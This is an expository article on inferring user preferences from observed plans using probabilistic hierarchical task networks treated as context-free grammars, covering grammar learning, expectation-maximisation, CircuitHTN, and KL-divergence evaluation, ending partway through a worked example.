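# Learning a user's preferences from demonstrated plans with hierarchical models

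## Plans, preferences and task hierarchies

In learning preferences from demonstrated plans, a system observes a person carrying out plans, such as the steps of a journey or a delivery, and infers what that person prefers so that it can later plan on their behalf. This artificial intelligence problem is part of value learning, the wider effort to infer what people want from evidence that a machine can then act on. Two families of methods address it. One treats the observed plans as sentences and searches for a grammar of tasks and subtasks that would generate the same plans about as often as they were observed. The other treats the person as a planner who chooses actions for their results, and infers the goals or rewards that would explain those actions.

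Suppose an assistant has a year's record of someone's travel and must book their next trip. Each past trip is a demonstration, an observed course of action from which the assistant can draw conclusions. It might learn what the person usually does, which is enough to predict future trips if the available choices stay the same. It might learn what the person prefers, which matters when the choices change. Or it might learn what the person is trying to achieve. For example, if the person goes to another city each month to visit a sister, a ticket there is no use once the sister has moved.

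*Learning Probabilistic Hierarchical Task Networks to Capture User Preferences* (Li, Cushing and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the difference between habit and preference with a poor graduate student who prefers to travel by car but usually walks. When someone else pays for the trip, an assistant that has learned only the habit will still propose walking.

Part of the difficulty is conceptual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) takes a preference to be a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a particular agent ranks one thing above another. A frequency is not comparative in this way, since we can know that the student walks on four days out of five without knowing what the student could have done instead.

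### Actions, plans and goals

In classical planning, the simplest form of automated planning, a state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, and everything outside the set counts as false. A primitive action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it can happen), add effects (facts that it makes true) and delete effects (facts that it makes false). For example, boarding a train might require that the traveller is on the platform. It would add the fact that the traveller is on the train and delete the fact that the traveller is on the platform. The state after an action is the previous state without the delete effects and with the add effects.

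A goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end, such as being in the destination city. A plan is a sequence of primitive actions. Each action's preconditions must hold when it is executed, and the goal must hold after the last action.

These definitions leave out preferences. If taking the train, taking the bus and hitchhiking all lead to the same city, all three count as plans, even for a traveller who would never hitchhike. That preference has to be represented separately.

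### Tasks and methods

Li and colleagues put that information into a hierarchical task network, or HTN. An HTN adds compound tasks to the primitive actions. Nobody can execute a compound task directly, so a planner must break it down. A method is a rule that names a compound task and lists the subtasks, compound or primitive, that may replace it. In the travel example, the top-level task is *travel*. One method replaces it with *go by train*, and another with *go by bus*. Further methods turn each of these into buying a ticket, getting in and getting out.

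Methods can also be recursive. *A Survey on Hierarchical Planning* (Bercher, Alford and Höller, 2019) gives the example of wiring up a home entertainment system. One method connects a disc player directly to a television, while another connects them through an intermediate device, which produces two smaller connection tasks of the same kind.

In standard HTN planning, a solution is an executable sequence of actions that the planner can obtain from the initial task by applying methods until only primitive actions remain. Li and colleagues also require that the sequence achieve the goal. A candidate plan must therefore pass two independent tests. It must be executable and reach the goal, and the methods must be able to produce it. They treat hitchhiking as a single action that passes the first test. To represent a traveller who loathes hitchhiking, the model includes no method that produces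 it, so it fails the second.

This is a slightly unusual use of HTNs, which were originally meant to make planning more efficient by guiding the planner towards a solution. Li and colleagues point out that this purpose is odd, since planning with an HTN is computationally harder than planning with primitive actions alone. Bercher and colleagues report that the general HTN planning problem is undecidable, while classical planning is decidable. The added difficulty makes sense if the hierarchy is a set of extra constraints on which plans are acceptable, because finding a plan that satisfies more constraints should be harder. Such constraints are a good way to represent a person's preferences.

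Many HTN planners also allow preconditions on the methods themselves. Oates (2026), in *But It Was True When I Checked*, gives the case of a robot whose only method for shipping an order requires an open loading bay. If maintenance can close the bay between the check and the method's first action, two established readings of the requirement disagree. One requires the bay to be open immediately before the first action. The other requires only that the bay was open at some earlier check, so the robot may ship through a closed bay. The two readings agree when all tasks come in a strict sequence. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out method preconditions, but this means that the preference for a method cannot depend on the circumstances.

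### Why a task hierarchy is a grammar

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for building sentences. Each rule replaces one abstract symbol, called a non-terminal, with a string of symbols, regardless of what surrounds that non-terminal. The process begins with a start symbol and ends when only words remain. An HTN has the same parts with different names.

| Task hierarchy | Grammar | Travel example |
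|---|---|---|
| Top-level task | Start symbol | travel |
| Compound task | Non-terminal | go by train |
| Method | Production rule | go by train → buy ticket, get in, get out |
| Primitive action | Word (terminal) | get in |
| Plan | Sentence | buy ticket, get in, get out |

In *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems*, Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2014) proved that HTNs whose methods list their subtasks in a fixed order generate exactly the context-free languages. To turn a context-free grammar into such an HTN, they make each production rule a method with the same symbols in the same order, and give the actions no preconditions or effects. To show that every such HTN generates a context-free language, they first ignore the preconditions, which leaves a context-free grammar. A finite automaton, a machine that only has to keep track of the current state, can then pick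 out the executable sequences. The HTN's plans are the sequences that the grammar generates and the automaton accepts, and the intersection of a context-free language with a language that a finite automaton recognises is also context-free.

The fixed order of subtasks matters because, without it, the actions of one subtask can fall between those of another, as when someone packs a bag between steps of booking a journey. Höller and colleagues showed that HTNs with unordered subtasks can generate sets of plans that no context-free grammar can. Li and colleagues keep subtasks ordered and call their formalism isomorphic to context-free grammars, which lets them use existing techniques for learning grammars from example sentences.

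The correspondence also helps an observer who already has the hierarchy. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) explains that a technique for reconstructing which production rules generated a string can be adapted to recover which methods generated a plan. An observer who sees *get in, buy ticket, get out* could then conclude that the traveller was carrying out *go by bus*. Learning preferences is harder because the observer has only the sequences of actions and must find the tasks and methods as well.

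### The travel grammar

An ordinary HTN can only accept or reject a plan. To represent degrees of preference, Li and colleagues attach a probability to each method, with the probabilities for each task's methods adding up to one. The result is a probabilistic HTN, or plan grammar. Li, Kambhampati and Yoon had introduced the idea in a shorter 2009 paper with the same title, because writing such hierarchies by hand is complex and error-prone.

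Their example, in the form in which the learning program would produce it, has seven rules:

```
Travel → A1 B2       0.8
Travel → A2 B1       0.2
B1     → A1 A3       1.0
B2     → A2 A3       1.0
A1     → buy ticket  1.0
A2     → get in      1.0
A3     → get out     1.0
```

The task names are meaningless because the program has to invent them. By convention, the rules are in Chomsky normal form, so each method yields either two tasks or one primitive action. This doesn't limit what the grammar can express, because any context-free grammar can be written in this form by adding auxiliary tasks.

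A parse is a tree that shows how the grammar derives a plan. For the train, *Travel* splits into A1 and B2, A1 becomes *buy ticket*, B2 splits into A2 and A3, and these become *get in* and *get out*. The probability of the parse is the product of the probabilities of the methods it uses, which is 0.8 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.8. For the bus, *Travel* splits into A2 and B1, which gives the plan *get in, buy ticket, get out*, since this traveller pays on board. This parse has probability 0.2. Hitchhiking is a primitive action in the domain, but no rule leads to it, so its probability is zero.

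Some grammars derive the same plan in more than one way. The probability of the plan is then the sum over its parses:

P(plan) = Σ (over parses of the plan) Π (over methods used in the parse) θ

where θ is the probability of a method. Suppose the first rule had probability 0.7 and the grammar had two more rules: *Travel* → C A3 with probability 0.1, and C → A1 A2 with probability 1. The new rules also produce *buy ticket, get in, get out*, with ticket and boarding now grouped together. The train plan has two parses, of probability 0.7 and 0.1, and its total is still 0.8. So two different hierarchies can have the same plan distribution, meaning the same probability for every plan, and no number of observed trips would tell them apart. Because a large grammar may allow a great many parses, Li and colleagues approximate the sum by its largest term, which here would give 0.7.

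A plan's probability in this model does not depend on whether the plan can be executed, so the train plan still has probability 0.8 on a day when no trains run.

### Reading probability as preference

The model described so far is a probability distribution over sequences of actions. To treat it as a model of preference, Li and colleagues explicitly assume that more probable plans are preferred. Under this assumption, the traveller prefers the train, with probability 0.8, to the bus, with probability 0.2, and the size of the gap indicates how strong the preference is.

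For a learned grammar, the assumption requires the observed plans to be a fair sample of what the person would choose on preference alone, and the graduate student's walks are not such a sample. Li and colleagues first grant the assumption and later correct for which plans were open to the user. A probability of zero needs even more caution, because the person may loathe the plan, or may never have thought of it or been able to carry it out.

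Economists have argued about a similar step for most of a century. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed what became known as revealed preference, which defines preferences in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. On that definition, an assistant that has learned the student's habits has nothing left to learn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the approach was highly influential, but economists have largely not followed him that far, and the prevailing view in economics and psychology now seems to be that preferences are mental rankings. A weaker version of the idea survives, in which choices are evidence of preferences, provided that the person chooses rationally. The assistant then needs an account of how preferences turn into behaviour, and its conclusions will be no better than that account.

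### Rewards and noisy choice

The second family of methods starts from such an account. Its usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function and a discount rate that makes later rewards count for less. The reward function gives each state or action a number that represents how much the agent values it. A policy describes the agent's behaviour by giving the probability of each action in every state. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given the rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes the rest of the process as given and tries to recover the reward function from observed behaviour.

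People do not always take the best action, so most such methods allow for error. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe, the most common model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice *c* is proportional to the exponential of its expected value:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × value of c)

The rationality parameter β sets how closely choice follows value. Suppose the train is worth 2 to a traveller and the bus 1. With β = 1, the weights are e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, so the traveller takes the train about 73% of the time. With β = 0, the traveller is equally likely to take either, and with β = 5, the traveller takes the train more than 99% of the time. A β of about 1.39 gives the 80% of the travel grammar. A gap in value ten times as wide with a β one tenth as large would also give 80%, because the observed odds depend only on the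 product of β and the gap.

If a traveller uses this formula to choose among a fixed set of whole plans, then for any β above zero, the more probable plan is also the more valued one. Under these conditions, Li and colleagues are right to equate probable with preferred, the assumption behind plan grammars.

Under the formula, the odds between two options never depend on which other options are available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count this among the formula's attractions. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say the formula violates the principle, citing a 1960 argument by Debreu. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right on the definition in terms of odds, but the property is not obviously desirable. If a second bus identical to the first is added, then with β = 1 the train's share drops from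 73% to 58%, though the traveller has no new reason to avoid the train.

A more basic doubt is whether people make the kind of errors that Boltzmann rationality assumes, which are random and less likely the worse they are. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational agent would have to know the value of every action exactly, which is a strange requirement for a model meant to capture people's limitations.

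Cundy and Filan describe a more ordinary failure. A person crossing a city chooses between walking and taking a taxi because both have worked before, and never considers borrowing a friend's bicycle, though it might be fastest. An observer who assumes the person weighed every option may conclude that they like sitting in taxis. A plan grammar would also misjudge the bicycle, giving it probability zero, the same as the hitchhiking that the traveller loathes.

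## Learning a plan grammar from observed plans

To learn a grammar like the one for train and bus trips, a program has to find the tasks, the methods and the probabilities, and it starts with nothing but the observed plans. Li and colleagues published an algorithm for this in 2009 and extended it in 2010 and 2014. They define the best grammar as the one that makes the observed plans most probable:

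H* = argmax (over grammars H) Π (over observed plans) P(plan | H)

Bayes' rule gives this result if every grammar with a fixed number of task symbols is equally probable before any plans are observed. The product also treats each plan as an independent draw from the user's preferences.

The algorithm can't try every possible grammar because there are far too many, so it works in two phases. First, a structure hypothesiser creates tasks and methods until every observed plan has a parse. Then expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model when part of the data is hidden, adjusts the probabilities of the methods. Neither phase is guaranteed to find the best grammar.

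Before either phase, Li and colleagues shorten every action to its name. A purchase that lists the customer, vendor, object, location, amount and currency becomes *buy*. Having fewer distinct symbols makes the grammar easier to learn, but the program can no longer distinguish a cheap ticket from an expensive one.

### Why the tasks have no labels

Programs that learn the grammar of a natural language can often start from sentences that people have annotated with categories such as noun phrase. Speakers share these categories, and dictionaries and informal grammars describe them. Li and colleagues argue that similar annotations are hard to get for a user's plans, because the tasks that would serve as categories exist only in that user's mind. One commuter may think of buying coffee as part of getting to work and another as a separate errand, and neither is likely to have written this down.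 Asking them would require the laborious interviews that learning from observation is meant to avoid.

Most earlier programs for learning HTNs did not have this problem, because people gave them the structure of the methods and the programs learned when each method applied. Li and colleagues' program has to invent every task below the top level. In *Learning User Plan Preferences Obfuscated by Feasibility Constraints* (2009), a companion paper on users whose options are limited, Li, Cushing and colleagues add that they designed these grammars for computers to read, not people.

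Without labels, there is also nothing to check an invented task against. Li and colleagues therefore judge a grammar by the plans it generates and mostly ignore how it groups the actions.

### Inventing tasks

The structure hypothesiser builds the grammar from the bottom up. In the 2010 version, it works as follows:

1. Give each primitive action its own task symbol, and rewrite the plans in these symbols.
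2. If the shortest remaining plan has only one or two symbols, add a method that derives it from the top-level task.
3. Otherwise, look for simple repetition, where a run of one symbol comes just before or after another symbol, as in *z s s s* or *s s s z*. If such runs are frequent and long enough, add a recursive method, *z → z s* or *z → s z*.
4. Otherwise, find the pair of adjacent symbols that occurs most often, and invent a new task that splits into that pair.
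5. Rewrite the plans with the new method wherever it applies, remove any plan that has shrunk to the top-level task, and return to step 2.

The thresholds in step 3 depend on how many plans remain and on their average length. The program detects only runs of a single symbol, so it at first misses the repetition in *z a b a b a b*. If *a b* becomes the most frequent pair, step 4 replaces it with a new symbol *s*. This turns the sequence into *z s s s*, where the program can detect the repetition.

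Li and colleagues illustrate the process with a traveller who can buy a day pass and ride the train repeatedly. They use two observed plans, one with a single ride and one with three:

```
Observed plans:     buy ticket, get in, get out
                    buy ticket, get in, get out, get in, get out, get in, get out

Action symbols:     A1 A2 A3
                    A1 A2 A3 A2 A3 A2 A3

Add S1 → A2 A3:     A1 S1
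                    A1 S1 S1 S1

Add A1 → A1 S1:     A1
                    A1
```

Once the plans are written in action symbols, the pair A2 A3 occurs four times, while A1 A2 and A3 A2 occur twice each. The program therefore invents S1 to stand for A2 A3, a ride that consists of getting in and getting out. The longer plan is now A1 followed by three copies of S1. From this repetition the program infers the recursive method A1 → A1 S1. Both plans then reduce to A1, which becomes the top-level task.

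This grammar generates days with two or ten rides, though the traveller never had such a day. It also generates a day with no rides, because A1 can become *buy ticket* immediately.

The published trace matches the 2009 pseudocode by Li and colleagues, in which the program looks for repetition first. In the 2010 pseudocode, the program checks for short plans first, which would change the result. Once the shorter plan had become A1 S1, the program would add *Travel* → A1 S1. The longer plan would shrink to *Travel* S1 S1, and if the program then detected the repetition, it would add *Travel* → *Travel* S1. In that grammar, every trip includes at least one ride.

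Frequency does not always determine how to group the actions. If both days had included just one ride, *buy ticket, get in* would have been as common as *get in, get out*, and the choice between them would have been arbitrary. The search is also greedy, meaning it takes the step that looks best at each point and never goes back to try another.

### Fitting the probabilities

The structure hypothesiser gives the methods random starting probabilities, which don't yet reflect the user's preferences. Fitting them requires counts of how often the user chose each method, but the observed plans contain only actions, and the parses that would show the chosen methods are hidden. Expectation-maximisation therefore alternates between estimating the parses from the current probabilities and recalculating the probabilities from those parses.

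In the first step, the program finds the single most probable parse of each plan. It starts with individual actions and works up to longer stretches of the plan. Let best(Z, i, j) be the probability of the best parse that derives actions *i* to *j* from task Z. For any stretch of more than one action:

best(Z, i, j) = max (over methods Z → X Y and split points k) θ × best(X, i, k) × best(Y, k + 1, j)

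Here *k* is the last action that belongs to X, and θ is the method's probability, as before. The formula works because every branch of a most probable parse must be the most probable way to derive its stretch of actions. Otherwise, replacing that branch with a more probable one would make the whole parse more probable. The program records the method and split point that give each maximum, so it can reconstruct the complete parse.

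A plan with *n* actions has on the order of *n*² stretches, and each can split in up to *n* places. With *r* methods to try, the running time is at most O(*n*³*r*) per plan, so doubling a plan's length can multiply the time by eight. Learning was still fast in Li and colleagues' experiments, taking at most 44 milliseconds per training plan on an ordinary PC of the time.

In the second step, the program treats those parses as correct and counts the methods in them. If M[Z] is the number of times that task Z appears, and M[Z → X Y] is the number of times that it splits into X and Y, the new probability is:

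P(Z → X Y) = M[Z → X Y] / M[Z]

These probabilities make the given parses as likely as possible, just as 0.7 is the best estimate of the chance of heads for a coin that lands heads seven times in ten. The new probabilities may change which parse of a plan is most probable, so the program repeats both steps until the probabilities settle.

The day-pass grammar settles immediately, since each plan has only one parse. A1 appears six times in the two parses. It splits into A1 S1 four times and becomes *buy ticket* twice, so these methods get probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The probability of a day with *k* rides is then (2/3)^k × 1/3:

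| Rides | Times observed | Probability in the traced grammar | Probability if the program checks for short plans first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

If more probable plans are preferred, the traced grammar implies that this traveller would most like to buy a day pass and then not travel. A planner would reject that sequence because it does not reach the destination. But both grammars also rank one ride above three, although the traveller chose each once. This illustration uses only two training plans, but it shows that the form of the methods can create a preference that is not in the data.

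### The effects of using one parse

The program assigns each plan to a single parse, so its method is called hard expectation-maximisation. The soft version would divide each plan among all its parses in proportion to their probability.

The difference matters when a grammar is ambiguous. Suppose a traveller has taken the train eight times and the bus twice. The program starts from the travel grammar, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1 for two parses of the train plan and 0.2 for the bus. The hard version assigns all eight train trips to the more probable parse. After one round the probabilities are 0.8, 0 and 0.2, so the second parse has been eliminated. The soft version would assign seven train trips to the first parse and one to the second, leaving the probabilities unchanged.

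Li and colleagues describe this bias towards less ambiguous grammars as a beneficial side effect. It also suits their best-parse approximation, which is exact when a plan has only one parse.

The huge number of possible parses, their main reason for using the hard version, is a weaker reason than it looks, because replacing the maximum in the formula with a sum adds up the probabilities of all the parses of a plan without listing them. This takes the same order of computation. The inside-outside algorithm, the usual soft method for probabilistic grammars, uses this sum.

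Li, Cushing and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Probabilistic Hierarchical Task Networks as Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars*, added a comparison with the inside-outside algorithm that the 2010 version lacked. They report that their approach was better at learning HTNs that represent user preferences. This is evidence that the algorithm improves on the standard technique, but it doesn't by itself justify using one parse. The inside-outside algorithm only fits probabilities to rules it already has, so the advantage could also come from how the structure hypothesiser chooses the rules.

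Hard expectation-maximisation also makes the result depend on the starting probabilities. If the train plan's two derivations had started at 0.1 and 0.7, the program would have kept the other one. The choice is harmless here because the train's total probability is 0.8 either way. But when several plans share a method, an early choice can affect the probabilities of other plans. The program discards any method whose probability reaches zero, so a later round cannot restore it.

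The result is therefore a local optimum, which further rounds do not improve, although a different start might have led to a better solution. In the 2009 version, Li and colleagues started each task's methods with equal probabilities, plus a little random noise to break ties. In 2010 they drew the starting values at random. Neither choice can recover a method that the structure hypothesiser missed, because the second phase never adds methods.

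The second phase, which fits the probabilities, is still essential. Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on training plans generated by known preference models, which served as simulated users. For non-recursive models with 50 tasks, fitting the probabilities reduced the KL divergence from 0.818 to 0.066. KL divergence measures how far the learned plan distribution is from the true one.

### Grammars that memorise

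A grammar could also give each training plan its own set of methods. Such a grammar would generate all the observed plans and no others.

No grammar can score higher than this one on the measure that the algorithm tries to maximise. In the day-pass example, it would give each of the two observed plans a probability of 1/2, so the probability of seeing both is 1/4, the highest that any distribution can achieve. The traced grammar gives the same data a probability of 2/9 × 8/81, or about 0.02. The memorising grammar's score is more than ten times as high, even though it gives a day with two rides zero probability.

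Li and colleagues warn that if the structure hypothesiser included such methods, the second phase would reduce the probability of all the others to zero. A memorised plan requires one choice at the top level, and after that each task has only one method, with probability 1. A parse that uses shared methods usually involves several choices, each of which lowers its probability. The memorised parse therefore tends to be the most probable and receive the whole count, which makes it still more probable in the next round.

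Li and colleagues assume that all grammars are equally plausible at the outset, so they have no preference for small grammars to count against memorising. Only the first phase guards against it. The structure hypothesiser builds tasks from frequent pairs, which makes different plans share methods, and detects repetition, which lets one rule cover plans of any length. It doesn't have to find the smallest possible grammar, because the second phase can delete unnecessary methods, but it must avoid proposing a separate set of methods for every plan.

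The learned grammars had 10–20% more tasks than the simulated users' original grammars when the originals had about 10 tasks, and about 60% more when they had 50. Li and colleagues think this may be a sign of overfitting (fitting the training plans too closely to generalise well), but they do not find it alarming because the learned grammars still matched the simulated users on plans outside the training data.

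In a package-delivery test, the result was compact enough to interpret by hand. The simulated user preferred planes to trucks, and fewer vehicles to more. From 100 plans, the program learned these methods for the top-level task:

```
movePackage → S0 S4                      0.58
movePackage → S0 S5                      0.25
movePackage → movePackage movePackage    0.17
```

S0 means *load*, S4 means *fly, unload*, and S5 means *drive, unload*. So the first method delivers a package by plane, the second delivers it by truck, and the third allows it to change vehicles. The program used seven tasks, while the model that generated the plans used eleven. A person can work out what the program's tasks mean, but they differ from the simulated user's own tasks, and nothing in the plans shows this difference.

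### Hierarchies that people can read

Li and colleagues only need a grammar that generates the right plans in the right proportions. When a robot works alongside people, they may also need to understand its model of the task. *Learning Hierarchical Task Networks with Preferences from Unannotated Demonstrations* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2021) presents CircuitHTN, an algorithm that produces compact hierarchies and retains the preferences for actions in the demonstrations.

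CircuitHTN learns without task labels, as the plan grammar does, but it also uses the state of the world at each step. It first builds a graph with a node for each combination of state and action, and links the nodes that follow one another in a demonstration. Each link's weight records how often the demonstrators took it.

The program then simplifies the graph the way an electrical engineer simplifies a network of resistors. If one node leads only to a second, and the second follows only the first, they are in series, and the program merges them into a sequence. If two nodes have the same single predecessor and the same single successor, they are in parallel, and the program merges them into a decision whose probabilities come from the weights. It continues until one node is left, which represents the whole task.

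Chen and colleagues illustrate this with three demonstrations of making a grilled cheese sandwich. All three begin with slicing bread and end with grilling, but in between one demonstrator adds sliced cheese, another adds tomato and sliced cheese, and the third adds tomato and shredded cheese. The two kinds of cheese that follow tomato are in parallel, so they become a decision with a probability of 1/2 for each. This decision is in series with adding tomato, so the two form a sequence. That sequence is in parallel with adding sliced cheese alone, which gives another decision, with a probability of 2/3 for the tomato sequence and 1/3 for sliced cheese alone.

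Some graphs contain paths that cross in ways that neither rule can simplify. For example, one person folds a napkin and another rolls it, and where the napkin goes depends on which they did. An extended version of the algorithm separates such paths by duplicating some of the nodes.

Chen and colleagues compared CircuitHTN with Li and colleagues' plan grammar on two kitchen tasks. In the first, ten people set a table with a simulated robot arm. The second used existing recordings of people making salads. The researchers trained each program on many sets of two to ten demonstrations, sampled plans from the learned hierarchies, and counted how often each action came before every other action, such as the plate before the fork. The extended CircuitHTN and the plan grammar both came close to the demonstrations on this measure. CircuitHTN needed far fewer tasks and was better at matching the range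 of salads people made.

The plan grammar also produced some failed salads. Chen and colleagues counted a salad as valid if it had lettuce, tomato, cheese and a complete dressing. All of CircuitHTN's plans met this standard, compared with 88–92% of the plan grammar's. The grammar can fail because its choices do not depend on what has already happened. The day-pass grammar can produce a traveller who never boards a train for the same reason. In Li and colleagues' design, a planner rejects such sequences. The test used plans sampled from the grammar alone, so it shows a weakness of the grammar as a model of behaviour but is not evidence against using it with a planner.

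CircuitHTN's reliability depends on stronger assumptions. The full state must be observable, every demonstration must complete the task correctly, and no action may undo the effects of another. Its graph also has no loops, so it could not learn from the day-pass example that a traveller may take any number of rides. Because its probabilities are frequencies in the demonstrations, it is no better than a plan grammar at separating preference from habit.

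### Hierarchies for solving new problems

*Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2026) uses hierarchies for their original purpose of making planning more efficient. Its program learns from solutions that a large language model (LLM) produces instead of from a person's demonstrations. The tasks have names, preconditions and effects from the start, so the program only has to learn methods for them.

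In their transport example, a package has to go from an address in one city to an address in another. The LLM provides a sequence of actions, a list of tasks, and the part of the sequence that carries out each task. The tasks are a truck journey to the airport, a flight, and another truck journey. The program simulates the actions to check that each is possible and that the package arrives. It then turns the solution into a series of exercises, from the simplest tasks to the complete delivery. A separate learning system works through the exercises and stores the methods that succeed.

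Xu and Muñoz-Avila tested this in four planning domains, including a version of the transport problem with its vocabulary replaced by random words. They compared it with a system that queried the LLM only when it had no suitable method for a task. With a limit of 30 requests, that system failed on the medium and large problems in two of the domains. The system that had practised on very small problems could reuse its methods on large ones. In the two simpler domains, however, practising first used more LLM input and output in total than learning along the way.

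These results concern efficiency, not users' preferences. The program keeps any method that achieves the task, even if nobody would choose it. For Li and colleagues' traveller, it would keep a method for hitchhiking.

### Hierarchies for following a demonstration

Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026), in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, ask whether a hierarchy helps a software agent follow demonstrations by people. Their program applies fixed rules to one recording instead of learning a hierarchy from many plans. It divides the recording where the user moves to a new part of the interface or switches from navigating to typing, and labels each group of actions.

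The researchers tested an agent based on one LLM, Claude Sonnet 4, on 85 tasks in Google Slides. Forty-three tasks had vague descriptions, such as making a slide look more professional, and 42 had precise ones. The agent attempted each task three times under each condition, and passed if at least two attempts succeeded. The main results for the vague tasks were as follows:

| Demonstration | Tasks passed | Gain over no demonstration | Significance (McNemar's test) |
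|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 of 43 (76.7%) | – | – |
| Flat list of actions | 37 of 43 (86.0%) | 9.3 points | p = 0.289 |
| Actions grouped into subgoals | 39 of 43 (90.7%) | 14.0 points | p = 0.031 |

A second test, which used all the individual attempts, gave p = 0.034 for the grouped demonstrations. On the precisely described tasks, no kind of demonstration made a significant difference. Xing and colleagues also compared groups with and without extra information, such as what should be true before and after each subgoal, and found no measurable benefit from including it.

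The evidence that hierarchical demonstrations are better than flat ones is much weaker than the evidence that they are better than no demonstrations. The 4.7-point gain over flat demonstrations comes from two tasks, and Xing and colleagues report no significance test for it. McNemar's test considers only the tasks whose outcomes differ, so it would give p = 0.5 if only two tasks differed and both favoured hierarchy.

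The results for individual tasks suggest a narrower benefit from grouping than the overall figures do. Grouped and flat demonstrations both enabled the agent to pass the same six tasks that it had failed without help. The difference came from two tasks that the agent passed with no demonstration or a grouped one, but that a flat one caused it to fail. In one of these, the flat list mixed together the steps for the title and the subtitle, which may explain the failure.

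The study measures task success, not preference. For example, when the task is to make a title and subtitle consistent, the agent passes if both have the same font size and weight, even if the person who gave the demonstration would never have chosen them.

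## Comparing the learned plan distribution with the true one

To test whether a grammar has captured someone's preferences, researchers need an independent record of those preferences. Getting one from real people would require interviews or experiments, so in 2009 Li and colleagues used simulated users instead. Each simulated user is a plan grammar that the researchers know, and it generates the training plans. The learning program receives only those plans, not the methods or probabilities behind them. The researchers then compare the plan distribution of the learned grammar with that of the original.

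Most of the simulated users were random grammars. For a grammar with *n* tasks, Li and colleagues gave the program 10*n* training plans and drew 100*n* plans for testing. They repeated this 100 times for each size and averaged the results. Some of the grammars had no recursion, so they could generate only a finite number of plans. In the others, 10% of the methods were recursive. The researchers also wrote two grammars by hand to express their own preferences, one for delivering packages and one for a robot that mines gold.

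### Why comparing the rules would reveal little

Most researchers who had built HTN learners directly compared the learned methods and conditions with the correct ones. A plan grammar would fail that test even if it predicted the user's plans perfectly. All the program's methods are in Chomsky normal form and its task names are made up, so Li and colleagues were certain its rules would look nothing like a real user's. For example, the travel grammar with two parses for the train plan has different rules from the original but the same plan distribution.

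A better test is whether two grammars give every plan the same probability, regardless of their rules, but no general procedure for checking this is known. According to *On the Computation of Distances for Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars* (de la Higuera, Scicluna and Nederhof, 2014), the problem is as hard as deciding whether two grammars have the same number of parses for every string, a long-standing open problem. A learned grammar will rarely match the original exactly anyway, so it is more useful to measure how far apart the two distributions are.

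### KL divergence

Li and colleagues take KL divergence as their ideal measure. If P is the true plan distribution and Q is the learned one:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ (over plans) P(plan) × log [P(plan) / Q(plan)]

For each plan, the formula takes the ratio of its true probability to its learned probability. It then averages the logarithms of these ratios, giving more weight to plans the user chooses more often. The result is zero if the distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit.

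Take the traveller who chooses the train with probability 0.8 and the bus with probability 0.2. If a program learns 0.7 and 0.3 instead, the divergence with natural logarithms is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) = 0.107 − 0.081 = 0.026. Other errors give these values:

| Learned probability of train | Learned probability of bus | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.026 |
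| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite |

The last row is infinite because the learned model gives the bus zero probability, though the traveller sometimes takes it. The opposite error, giving probability to a plan the traveller never takes, raises the divergence much less. A model that gives hitchhiking a probability of 0.1 and divides the rest between train and bus in the correct proportions has a divergence of only about 0.105, even though one in ten of its proposals is a plan the traveller loathes. Exchanging P and Q would make the divergence infinite for this model and finite for the one that omits the bus.

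A low divergence also doesn't guarantee that the model ranks the plans correctly. If the traveller takes the train 55% of the time and the model learns 45%, the divergence is 0.02, but the model ranks the plans in the wrong order. A model that learns 51% for the traveller who takes the train 80% of the time has a divergence of 0.18 and the right ranking. The second model is more useful for an assistant that only has to choose between two plans. Li and colleagues scored such pairwise choices instead in later experiments. Researchers who infer rewards use other measures, such as reward distances and regret.

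### Leaving out the missing plans

Calculating KL divergence for plan grammars is difficult because a recursive grammar generates infinitely many plans. De la Higuera and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute it for every pair of probabilistic context-free grammars. The divergence is infinite if the first grammar generates any string that the second does not, and no algorithm can always determine whether such a string exists. They also proved that several other common distance measures are uncomputable.

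An estimate from samples avoids the infinite sum, but it makes zero probabilities more common, since a rare plan may be absent from a sample even if the grammar can generate it. In their 2010 version, Li and colleagues therefore used a truncated measure:

1. Draw *X* plans from the original grammar and *X* from the learned one.
2. Discard every plan that does not appear in both samples.
3. Renormalise, so that the remaining frequencies in each sample add up to one.
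4. Calculate the KL divergence between the two sets of frequencies.

The result is always finite. Each remaining plan makes up at least 1/*X* of each sample, so no ratio can exceed *X* and the divergence cannot exceed log *X*. With 1,500 plans in each sample, the maximum is about 7.3.

But the second step discards the evidence of some of the worst errors. The following example is invented for illustration and does not come from the experiments. A user takes the train half the time, the bus 30% of the time and a bicycle 20% of the time. The learned grammar never produces the bicycle plan:

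| Plan | True probability | Learned probability | True probability after discarding the bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 |
| Bus | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 |
| Bicycle | 0.2 | 0 | – |

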